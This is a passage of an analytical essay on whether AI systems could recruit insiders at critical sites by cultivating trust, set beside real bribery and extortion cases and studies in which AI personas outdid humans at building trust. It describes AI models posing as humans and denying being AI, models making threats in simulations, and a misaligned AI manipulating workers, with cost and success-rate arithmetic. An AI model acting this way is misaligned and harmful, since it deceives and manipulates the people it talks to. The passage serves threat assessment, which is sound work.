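Kriuchkov also claimed earlier successes, including a recruit who still worked for his company three and a half years after helping the group. He had good reason to invent such stories, since he was trying to calm a nervous recruit. His mention of a project that collapsed because the recruit failed is easier to believe, because it didn't help his pitch.

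A federal court sentenced him to ten months, most of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 and leave the country.

This case is not a clear example of a direct offer. Kriuchkov used an old acquaintance and was generous before he asked for anything, which is a case officer's method compressed into a few days. According to the FBI, the employee cooperated with its investigation out of patriotism towards the United States and a sense of obligation to Tesla, and he asked for no reward. A longer friendship might have worked better, but loyalty of that kind might well have withstood a few more months of it.

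### A stranger writes to the BBC

A later recruiter made an offer without first spending time with the target. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes a message he received in July 2025 on Signal, an encrypted chat app. The sender offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor, then played along.

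The sender claimed to be a "reach out manager" for Medusa, a criminal group that rents out ransomware, the malware used to extort companies. He soon raised the offer to 25 per cent of a ransom that he thought could reach tens of millions. He promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, to prove good faith. He asked Tidy to run a piece of code on his work laptop and report the result.

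After three days Tidy stalled, and the sender set a deadline. Tidy's phone then began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account every minute or so. Attackers use this technique hoping that a victim will press "accept" by mistake or out of irritation. Tidy called the security team, which cut him off from every BBC system as a precaution. That evening the sender apologised and said the offer still stood. When Tidy didn't reply for a few days, the sender deleted their account and disappeared.

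The gang wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access, and it may never have realised that he was a journalist. The sender claimed that insiders had helped the gang get into a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider, but Tidy doesn't say that anyone confirmed this. Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) cites Tidy's experience as part of a rising trend of ransomware gangs recruiting insiders. Rapid7 sells security products, so its claim of a rising trend needs support from independent figures.

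Still, Tidy's account shows how little effort a gang now needs to approach someone. The recruiter worked entirely online, and when the bribe stalled he tried to get in without Tidy's agreement.

### $200 a picture

Criminals had already found more willing sellers at Coinbase's customer support contractors. Coinbase is the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Their staff could see customers' personal details, which the criminals used to pose as Coinbase and trick people into handing over their cryptocurrency.

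Customers suing TaskUs, a contractor with a service centre in Indore, India, give the most detailed version. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports their allegation that criminals paid workers $200 for each picture of a customer's account. One employee allegedly took up to 200 pictures on some days between September 2024 and January 2025, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. She and an accomplice allegedly recruited colleagues, and the plaintiffs cite a former employee who says team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs calls the allegations "entirely without merit" and says it found only two employees who stole data.

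The alleged price of $200 a picture is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Pictures of 10,000 accounts would have cost $2 million. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and buying all their data at that rate would have cost nearly $14 million, compared with the $20 million ransom the criminals later demanded. They may have paid for only some of the pictures, or the plaintiffs' figure may be too high. Even a much lower rate would have been tempting. White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, cites reports that these support workers earned less than $5,000 a year, so 25 pictures at the alleged price would have brought in more than a year's pay.

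No worker seems to have exposed the scheme by refusing a bribe. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that the company's own monitoring had detected the improper access. *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the company had been dismissing workers for months, but recognised that this was a single campaign only when the ransom demand arrived on 11 May 2025. Coinbase refused to pay and offered $20 million for information leading to arrests and convictions. It first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, and later reported $307 million in expenses (Fortune, 2025). Police in India had arrested a former support worker by December, according to *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (Bloomberg, 2025). The lawsuit against TaskUs is continuing, although a judge dismissed some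 of the claims in July 2026, according to *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026).

If the plaintiffs are right, a few direct offers spread through an office and reached the supervisors who should have noticed. An outside recruiter might have needed months to get that far, but colleagues already trusted each other. Friends and relatives likewise recruited some of the American spies Herbig studied.

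### A password for 5,000 reais

The case closest to critical infrastructure happened in Brazil. C&M Software connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's instant-payment system, Pix, which about three-quarters of Brazilians use. On 30 June 2025 thieves used the company's connection to drain reserves from several institutions.

Police soon arrested one of C&M's junior developers, a 48-year-old who had changed careers late. *Hackers Meet Brazilian IT Tech Outside Bar* (Stahie, 2025) reports that a stranger who already knew what the developer did for a living approached him outside a bar in March. The developer told police he sold his login, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. CyberInsider puts the price at 5,000 reais, about $900, and reports that he later accepted another 10,000 reais for technical work inside the system.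 The second offer came two weeks after the first.

The Associated Press' *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack* reports that the usual figure of $100 million covers only one institution and that the total loss could be higher. CyberInsider puts the loss at about 800 million reais, or $140 million, from six institutions. The authorities froze roughly 270 million reais, according to OODA Loop's *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack*. Even if the thieves took only $100 million, they paid the developer about $27 for every million dollars they took.

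He was probably one weakness among several, since experts told Central Banking (*Brazil's 'biggest-ever' heist highlights cyber security gaps*) that the banks could have prevented the theft with basic security measures. The thieves were presumably after only the money, but the crime also disrupted C&M's service because the central bank suspended part of the company's operations.

This is the best case on record for the view that relationships are unnecessary. The developer was a trusted employee with access to a national payment system. Within about a month, a stranger got him to sell that access and then to do more. For the next three months, he apparently told nobody who could have stopped the theft.

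### The cases that emerged in 2026

Coinbase disclosed another insider in 2026, a contractor who improperly viewed the data of about 30 customers the year before. It dismissed the contractor and told the customers. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026) suggests that criminals may have bribed the contractor, but nobody has established that. The company's security team caught this breach after it had affected far fewer customers.

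An American court also sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a defence contractor, to 87 months in prison for selling parts of his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and other property. Williams held a senior post, so it is not only poorly paid staff who sell secrets. As in the Brazilian and Coinbase cases, the crime did not involve breaking anything the employer ran.

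All these buyers wanted something they could resell or use to steal. Ransom and fraud bring in money that covers the bribe. A blackout earns nothing unless somebody pays to end it, so a buyer would otherwise need a political reason to want one. A criminal gang would therefore have less reason to buy sabotage than a hostile state would. A misaligned AI might also have a reason, but it would need its own money.

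### Fear

Threats cost less than bribes, but the person making them needs a hold over the worker. The Northern Bank robbers got one by taking hostages. The robbery was over within about a day, and the two bank officials had no real chance to refuse. But the gang had to send armed men to two homes, which a remote recruiter can't do without hiring people.

Online blackmailers usually use sexual images. In sextortion, they threaten to release sexual images or messages unless the victim pays or obeys, and they normally demand money. In 2018 American military investigators identified 442 service members as victims of a scheme run by prisoners in South Carolina with smuggled phones. The prisoners posed as young women on dating sites and exchanged pictures with the men. Then someone pretending to be the girl's father or a police officer claimed that she was under age and demanded payment. The victims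 lost more than $560,000, or roughly $1,300 each on average.

The prisoners had a hold over hundreds of people in uniform and used it to get small sums. Similarly, the scam compound wrote to a port officer because he might have savings. A criminal who wants money may not think of selling a soldier's access, or may not know a buyer, but he could learn that access can be sold and who would buy it.

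Intelligence services have also used the threat of exposure to get secrets. In the mid-1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. The KGB threatened to expose him, and he passed it naval documents for about seven years, until his arrest in 1962. He also took the KGB's money and spent it conspicuously, so by the end it would have been hard to tell whether he was spying out of fear or for the income.

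Cases in which online extortionists demanded access or information are hard to count, because a worker who gave in would have to admit to both the images and the breach of trust, while one who paid $1,000 would have to admit only to the images. The 442 service members are also a poor guide to how many targets give in, since investigators would not have learned of a man who blocked the sender and told nobody.

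Threats can also do serious harm to the victim. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American authorities identified at least 12,600 minors who were victims of financial sextortion and linked at least 20 suicides to the crime. These figures can't give a rate for adults with security clearances, but they show that some victims see no way out even when the demand is only for money. A worker who faces prison as well as humiliation might feel more trapped.

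### The three levers compared

Recruiters who rely on affection, payment or fear face different costs, and get different kinds of recruit.

| | Affection | Payment | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for scammers, months or years for spies | Days or weeks | Hours or days once the recruiter has a hold |
| Main cost | The recruiter's time | From $200 for a picture to a promised $1 million, often due only on success | Little money, but the hold may be hard to get |
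| Reliability | Good while the relationship lasts | The recruit may bargain, cheat or sell to someone else | The recruit wants to escape and may do as little as possible, or break down |
| Chance of a report | Low until the request | Highest when the offer arrives | Lower if reporting reveals a secret, but high once hostages are safe |
| Second use | Often, for years | Likely if the money continues | Possible with a secret, unlikely with a hostage |

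The table makes the levers look more separate than they are. A worker who has taken one payment has given the recruiter evidence against him, and the threat of exposure can then secure the next act. The Tesla employee, while pretending to negotiate, said he was sure the group would find some leverage to make him keep his side of the deal. In Brazil, the second offer went to a man who had already sold his password and could hardly report the new offer without confessing to the first sale.

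Befriending a worker can give a recruiter an opening for money or threats, since a friend hears about debts and secrets. A relationship could also settle disputes over advance payment, like the one that took up so much of Kriuchkov's time in Nevada.

### The moment when a target can report

People who expect AI to cultivate insiders can reply that bribes and threats, unlike friendly conversation, give the target a clear moment to call security. The Tesla employee heard a criminal proposal on 3 August, and the FBI was listening in within four days.

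A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a recruiter approaches the workers at one site in turn, and stops when somebody accepts or somebody reports. Let a be the chance that a worker accepts and r the chance that he reports, with everyone else ignoring the approach. If the site has plenty of workers, the chance that the recruiter gets an acceptance before a report is

a / (a + r).

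If 2 per cent of workers accepted a recruiter's approach and 10 per cent reported it (both figures are invented), a recruiter who kept approaching workers until one accepted or reported him would succeed one time in six. If cultivation cut reporting to 1 per cent and left acceptance unchanged, he would succeed two times in three. Cultivation could therefore be worth months of effort even if it never made anyone more willing to do harm.

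Cultivation probably wouldn't cut reporting by that much in every case, because it only postpones the request, and even the East German Romeos prepared for a refusal. But by the time of the request, a target has more to lose by reporting, because she would have to explain months of contact and may already have broken small rules.

Reporting is a weaker defence against threats than against bribes. The Tesla employee could report a bribe and come out of it well, because he had done nothing wrong. A worker threatened with exposure has to reveal his secret to report the threat, perhaps to the employer who decides whether he keeps his clearance. If the recruiter has chosen the secret well, the worker may say nothing even when there is a clear moment to report.

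Recruiters who stay in their own country also lose less when a target reports them. Kriuchkov went to jail because he was in the United States, while the man who wrote to Tidy closed an account. An AI system making the same offers would have no officer who could be arrested, and language models can easily do the job of a "reach out manager", which consists of writing to strangers and haggling. AI systems may also be able to use threats, since models in Anthropic's simulations made them.

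When a target reports an approach, the employer can still act on it. The BBC disconnected Tidy's accounts within hours and later restored them with added protections, and a company can warn the rest of its staff. This matters less at a large support centre, where a criminal can try hundreds of people with the same access or come back through another contractor. In a control room with a dozen operators, one report could put the other eleven on guard, so a recruiter who needs one of them has a much stronger reason to go slowly.

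## Can an AI earn trust as well as a person can?

People who expect AI to cultivate insiders at scale assume that a model could keep a stranger's trust for weeks or months on its own. Nobody has tested this over months, but researchers have run shorter tests.

### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam workers, also ran the experiment that comes closest to cultivation. They told volunteers, mostly from one university's community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One stranger was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI. Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished it, 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries.

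Both partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers adapted from scammers' manuals and victims' chats. The conversations stayed platonic and moved from light subjects to more personal ones. The AI partner had a life story and a personality to keep to. It kept a record of earlier conversations, waited a plausible time before replying, and got back in touch if the volunteer went quiet. It ran on two commercial models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to deny being an AI.

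At the end of the week, the volunteers rated their trust in each partner on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI averaged 3.78 and the person 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, WIRED). The p-value was 0.007, meaning that if volunteers really trusted both equally, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether a volunteer could confide in the partner. Its lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). The difference would matter to a recruiter, because a worker who confides in a friend gives away information, but one who commits a crime for a friend also relies on him not to get her caught.

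On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the 22 volunteers (ten people), and the person persuaded 18 per cent (four people).

The volunteers also sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected it was an AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked her friend whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot someone's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. Greenberg reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that they were talking to an AI.

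### Weak points in the experiment

Ten volunteers installed the AI's app and four installed the person's, a difference of six people. Every volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, then six volunteers said yes only to the AI and none only to the person. If the two partners were equally persuasive, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

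The requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for feedback on a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve. Many people would sooner do a friend a favour than download a game. The researchers used two apps so that volunteers would not notice the same request twice, but swapping the apps between the partners for half of the volunteers would have shown how much the app mattered.

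The AI's human rivals were university recruits who had six hours' training and chatted as part of their jobs. Greenberg calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, but Gressel and colleagues say these recruits lacked the months of practice and the desperation of real scam workers, and probably did worse than a syndicate would. A KGB officer or an East German Romeo spy would presumably have been much harder to beat.

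Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out for lack of time or interest. They left both partners at once, so this doesn't obviously favour either. But a recruiter would also lose people who got bored, and if none of the ten would have installed anything, the AI's success rate falls from 46 to 31 per cent.

The study's rules made trust easier to earn than it would be in a real recruitment. Volunteers had to talk to each partner every day, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most strangers stop answering. The partners also introduced themselves as members of the study team, which implied that a university had vouched for their safety. The request was trivial too, since it took only a minute's download, whereas a control-room operator asked to do something illegal would have much more to lose. Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the installations as a forecast of how many people would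 lose money.

A few of the weaknesses may instead make the study understate how much trust a recruiter could earn. Educated volunteers who use AI may be harder to fool than the average scam victim, and a real recruiter could use pictures and calls and take more than seven days.

The experiment makes it likely that an AI of early 2025 could keep up a week's friendship at least as well as a briefly trained person. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) goes further, citing the installation figures as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators in sustained trust-building, but one week and six people are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

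When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, compared with the 11 or so expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and compare it to scam victims recognising the warning signs afterwards. The volunteers may also have noticed oddities all along but had no reason to connect them. Either way, telling people that an AI may be present seems to help them identify it. But the volunteers had a real person to compare it with, which a technician with one online friend would not have.

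### What researchers have measured on newer models

The published retests mostly concern whether a model will pose as a person. In the original work, Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each 100 times, in five wordings, whether it was an AI. None ever disclosed that it was.

Greenberg reports July 2026 results for three later models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner said it was unethical to deceive people with AI and demanded an admission. When asked simply whether they were bots, GPT-5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude Opus 5 in none. A worker with doubts about a friend would probably ask the simple question, perhaps as a joke.

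Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model in the experiment was no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, and that the friendly part gives a model much less to object to. A recruiter who made the request himself would need AI mostly for the friendly part, where the 97 per cent figure may not apply.

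Models have also become friendlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming experiences of their own. The average score rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

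None of this measures whether people trust newer models more. Newer models would probably do at least as well as the 2025 models in a repeat of the seven-day experiment, but a model that more often admits to being an AI could do worse.

### Persuasion in one sitting

Researchers have tested newer models more thoroughly on changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, texted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted about a neutral topic.

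The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for an average of eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After practising against the same AI, 43 of them competed again and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

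When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits, and the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

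In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

An AI recruiter posing as a human friend would have to give up most of this advantage, because people can't type 300 words in a second. The AI in the seven-day experiment wrote short messages with pauses and still won more trust than its rivals, so it must have had some other strength. Volunteers praised it as a good listener. It may also have faced weaker opponents than world-class debaters. An AI that people know to be an AI, such as an assistant at work, doesn't need to slow down. So the persuasion results apply most directly to Dassanayake and colleagues' worry about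 staff who talk to a misaligned system every day.

Persuading someone in 15 minutes also differs from winning their trust over months. People can judge a policy argument for themselves without trusting whoever makes it, but an operator whose AI friend asked them to leave a valve open would have to take its word that this was harmless.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after four and a half months its effect on giving was undetectable. The fading would matter less to a recruiter who wrote every day. But it is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get used to them, a question the researchers leave for future work.

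Over months, an operator also has time to mention the friend to a husband or shift supervisor, who might try to persuade her otherwise. All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust.

### Does the partner have to seem human?

People grow close to an AI even without believing it is human, though that belief helps. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes swapping answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, half written by students and half by PaLM 2, a Google model, in early 2024.

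When the questions were personal and the students thought their partner was a person, they felt closer to the AI than to real people (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). With small talk, they felt slightly closer to real people, but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI's answers contained more about feelings and private life, all of it invented, and students who received more of these disclosures shared more in return. Students told that their partner was an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies, but they still felt closer at the end than at the beginning.

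Kleinert and colleagues also had the students play a game in which they could entrust money to the partner. Nearly half handed over the maximum, so many that the researchers could not use the results. People in experiments evidently trust strangers readily when the stakes are small, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from an installed app.

Kirk and colleagues ran a longer test in which the partner was openly an AI. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it encouraged a relationship. On 100-point scales, the versions that encouraged one made people feel about 10 points more understood, and about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. People also relied on these versions slightly more. Moderate warmth worked best, but too much put people off.

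People got rather little joy from the attachment. In the first session they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the lead had fallen to 4. From week to week, people felt less understood but sadder at parting. A human recruiter who noticed a friend's interest fading could suggest a trip or a dinner, but an AI would have to revive it with words.

People were willing to share personal information even without much warmth. Their willingness averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, including the cold and formal ones, and the warm versions raised it by only about 2.5 points. A recruiter might therefore learn about a worker's debts, grievances or secrets well before the worker felt much affection. But most people in the study could assume that a properly run experiment would keep what they shared confidential, and a worker has less reason to assume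 that of a stranger's app.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic AI, which agrees with users and praises them too readily. After three weeks with it, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. Most of those given a choice preferred it because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

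People who seek out AI companions describe stronger bonds. In the interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people valued a partner who answered at any hour, asked little of them and would not think badly of their past. One chatted with their companion from waking until falling asleep. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), the companions pushed for closer relationships. One woman's romance began when her AI added a line to an essay thanking "my human partner". Another took it as proof that her companion cared when he brought up small details from days before. This is some evidence that memory matters, although when Kirk and colleagues gave the AI access to past chats, it did not make people like the AI more.

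Some of these attachments last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Three-quarters of that group were still using chatbots. Those who weren't reached may have lost interest, since people who still cared about their companions were probably more likely to answer. The study also linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Lonelier people may keep their companions longer, but either way they would have fewer friends to raise doubts about a recruiter.

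These users went looking for a companion, and a recruiter would have to reach people who had not. People who turn to AI for companionship may not be rare, however. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33 per cent of British adults had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, though only 4 per cent did so daily. Most used general-purpose assistants. An outside criminal or government would not control those assistants and would need to supply its own persona, whereas a misaligned model that was already somebody's confidant would not.

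### Doing something for a chatbot

Studies of attachment measure feelings, disclosure and whether people follow advice about their own lives. A recruiter needs the worker to act for the recruiter's benefit, which has not happened in the known cases involving chatbots.

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to. Users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Their campaign was close to the sincere advocacy that Dassanayake and colleagues imagine, but they also wanted back something they enjoyed, and there is no sign that the model had asked them to campaign.

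On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the Replika app that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it encouraged him. He had already applied for jobs that might have brought him near the royal family, so the companion supported a plan he had brought to it. The case is evidence that an AI can keep approving of a person's plan until he commits a serious crime, but it is weak evidence that an AI could give the idea to somebody who did not already have it.

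### Voice, video and meeting in person

Faked voices and faces remove one of the easier ways to catch an invented friend. Most of the 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described using face-swapping software on short video calls to convince targets that the persona was real. The recruiter chooses when to call and for how long, so the fake has to be convincing for only a few minutes during weeks of texting. Face-swapping still needs a person in front of the camera, but a fully synthetic caller could take calls at any hour without one, always with the same face and voice.

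Criminals can also use fakes to steal large sums without first building a relationship with the victim. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. The criminals relied on the employee's trust in his real colleagues. This method works only until one of those colleagues gets involved.

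It is less clear that a voice or face makes an invented friend more persuasive. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. How emotionally dependent people became was affected by the mode, the subject of the conversation and how much they trusted the chatbot at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. A recruiter would probably find calls most useful for settling doubts.

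If a worker insists on meeting in person, an AI can't comply. Scammers avoid meeting by claiming to live abroad, and victims accept that excuse for months. An AI posing as an engineer at a neighbouring utility would have the most plausible reason to discuss work with an operator, but its refusals to meet would be harder to explain.

An AI recruiter could hire someone to meet the target in person, as AI agents have already hired people to run errands. But the stand-in would have to look like the person on the video calls and know what was said in months of private conversation, and could later tell the police.

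Case officers also preferred to meet recruits in person because it helped them assess the recruits. An AI could do some of this assessment on a video call if the worker left the camera on.

Scammers can evidently talk people out of their savings without ever meeting them, and Iran's handlers got classified footage from a reservist over the internet. The recruits who fell in love and spied for years did meet their lovers in person, but some did not meet them often. The translator at the American embassy who spied for East Germany saw her Romeo only about once a month, so an AI that wrote every day might need a human accomplice for only a few evenings a year.

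## How far does scale make up for a low success rate?

Most control-room operators would probably never harm the system they run, however much they liked an online friend. People who expect AI to cultivate insiders at scale can accept this, because their argument requires only a small minority who would. They also assume that each friendship costs very little and that the rare willing person has the right job.

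### How many people one handler can run

In management, span of control is the number of people one supervisor can direct effectively. *ICS Principle*, guidance from the American disaster agency FEMA, puts it at three to seven during an emergency. For a recruiter, it means the number of relationships he can manage at once.

Intelligence services rarely publish how many informants each officer handles, but the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, became public after the state collapsed. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive, the Stasi's Main Department I, which watched over the armed forces, had 2,223 posts in 1989, half of them for officers who ran informants. It had 22,585 informants in 1987. If little changed between those years, each handler had about 20 informants.

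Not all of those relationships were active. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), from the German agency that kept the Stasi's files, warns that the statistics count files, many of which lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods. The handlers also had an easy job by the standards of espionage, because their informants lived under the government they were reporting to and nobody risked arrest for meeting. An officer running spies abroad could presumably manage far fewer than 20.

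Police handlers can also manage only so many informants. In 2005, reviewers of an Australian police unit that ran high-risk informants agreed with its managers that it was close to capacity and that taking on many more could put the management of informants at risk, according to Victoria Police's *Evaluation of Dedicated Source Unit* (2020). The published version leaves out how many informants the unit had.

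Scam workers run more relationships, though the number varies. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil chatted with more than 100 people in a shift. Another worker, Okindo, had to keep at least ten American estate agents in conversation at all times, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). His bosses wanted at least two of them to deposit money every day. If he met that quota with only ten targets, the average conversation lasted five days at most. The Stasi's informants cooperated for an average of six to ten years or longer, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

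This difference in depth explains much of the gap. A handler also has to do work that a scam worker can skip. The UK government's *CHIS Use and Conduct Authorisation Process* makes handlers responsible for an informant's day-to-day security and welfare. They have to assess the risks, pass on any concerns about the informant's personal circumstances, and record every contact and payment. Mistakes are also more serious for handlers, because confusing two informants could get one killed, whereas a scam worker who confuses two victims may lose one as a target.

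An AI system could take over the record-keeping and would not need sleep. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the AI partner summarized each day's chat and reread its summaries before replying. But software that can store thousands of conversations still can't easily tell whether the people in them are lying, a problem Iran's handlers already had.

A recruiter who wants one act of sabotage has less to do than a handler who wants ten years of documents, because he doesn't have to keep the recruit safe afterwards and may not care what happens to him. The number of people he can work on at once could therefore be closer to a scam worker's than to a spy handler's, and with AI it could be much larger than either.

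### What a month of AI conversation costs

Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates had not automated their chats mainly because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for AI. We can roughly check this, because AI companies charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. The table shows one set of assumptions for a month-long conversation with one person.

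| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Replies by the AI | 50 a day for 30 days, so 1,500 |
| Tokens read before each reply | 6,000 |
| Tokens written in each reply | 50 |
| Price of reading | $3 per million tokens |
| Price of writing | $15 per million tokens |

The number of replies is generous, since Gressel and colleagues used 30 to 50 turns a day in the sample scam dialogues they wrote to test safety filters. Their AI partner sent messages of 10 to 30 words, which fit within 50 tokens. Before each reply it reread its life story, its plan for the day, the daily summaries and the recent messages, and 6,000 tokens is a guess at their combined length. The prices are about what Anthropic charged in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the messages in the experiment. They are only a starting point, because prices vary widely between models and change often.

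With these assumptions, a month of conversation costs

1,500 × (6,000 × $3 + 50 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $28.

Rereading accounts for $27 of this. A model that reasoned privately for 1,000 tokens before each reply would bring the total to about $51, and a model with prices ten times as high would cost $280.

Scammers seeking workers with American accents promised them up to $1,100 a month plus commission, according to The Washington Times (2026). At $1,100 a month, a worker who kept up ten conversations, as Okindo had to, would cost $110 a month per conversation. He could just about match the AI's 50 replies a day to each person by sending one every two minutes for 16 hours. A worker with a hundred conversations, like Koorimannil, would cost only $11 per conversation, but he could not write nearly as much in any of them. An AI that sent each person only ten replies a day would cost about $6 per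 conversation.

AI therefore looks cheaper than a worker who receives the promised wage, but many trafficked workers don't receive it, and their captors charge them for their upkeep. Some captives also bring in money. One told Gressel and colleagues that his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. A captive who handles ten conversations is cheaper than the AI if he costs his captors less than $280 a month, which seems quite possible, so the insiders may well have been right about their own business.

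But their answer has little relevance to anyone who doesn't have captive workers. A foreign intelligence service would compare AI with trained, salaried officers. Using AI to talk to 50 operators for a year would cost about $17,000, provided the system condensed old summaries to stop them growing. Talking to 20,000 people for one month would cost $560,000 if they all kept answering, though most would not. The full $560,000 is close to the $500,000 that Egor Kriuchkov's group offered a single Tesla employee.

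A recruiter would also have to pay for accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often pay $70 to $100 for an identity to set up a profile. If each profile could approach 20 people, reaching 20,000 would take 1,000 profiles and cost $70,000 to $100,000. The recruiter would also need someone to build and maintain the system. A government or a successful criminal gang could afford this, so cost is unlikely to stop them.

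### Twenty thousand strangers and fifty operators

Suppose that 1 person in 20,000 would do the harmful act after being cultivated and that 1 in 1,000 would report the approach. Nobody has measured either rate, and both figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works. If p is the chance that any one person does the act, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one of n people does it is

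1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A recruiter who approaches 20,000 people can expect one recruit on average, but may get none or several. His chance of getting at least one is 63 per cent. He can also expect 20 reports, and the chance of at least one report is almost 100 per cent.

Now suppose he needs someone who can open a particular set of switches, and only 50 people can. Identifying them is a separate problem, but even with all 50 names, his chance of recruiting one is 0.25 per cent. The chance of at least one report is about 5 per cent, so he is roughly 20 times as likely to be reported as to succeed. The table shows what happens when one of the rates changes.

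| People approached | Chance that each does the act | Chance that each reports | At least one recruit | At least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
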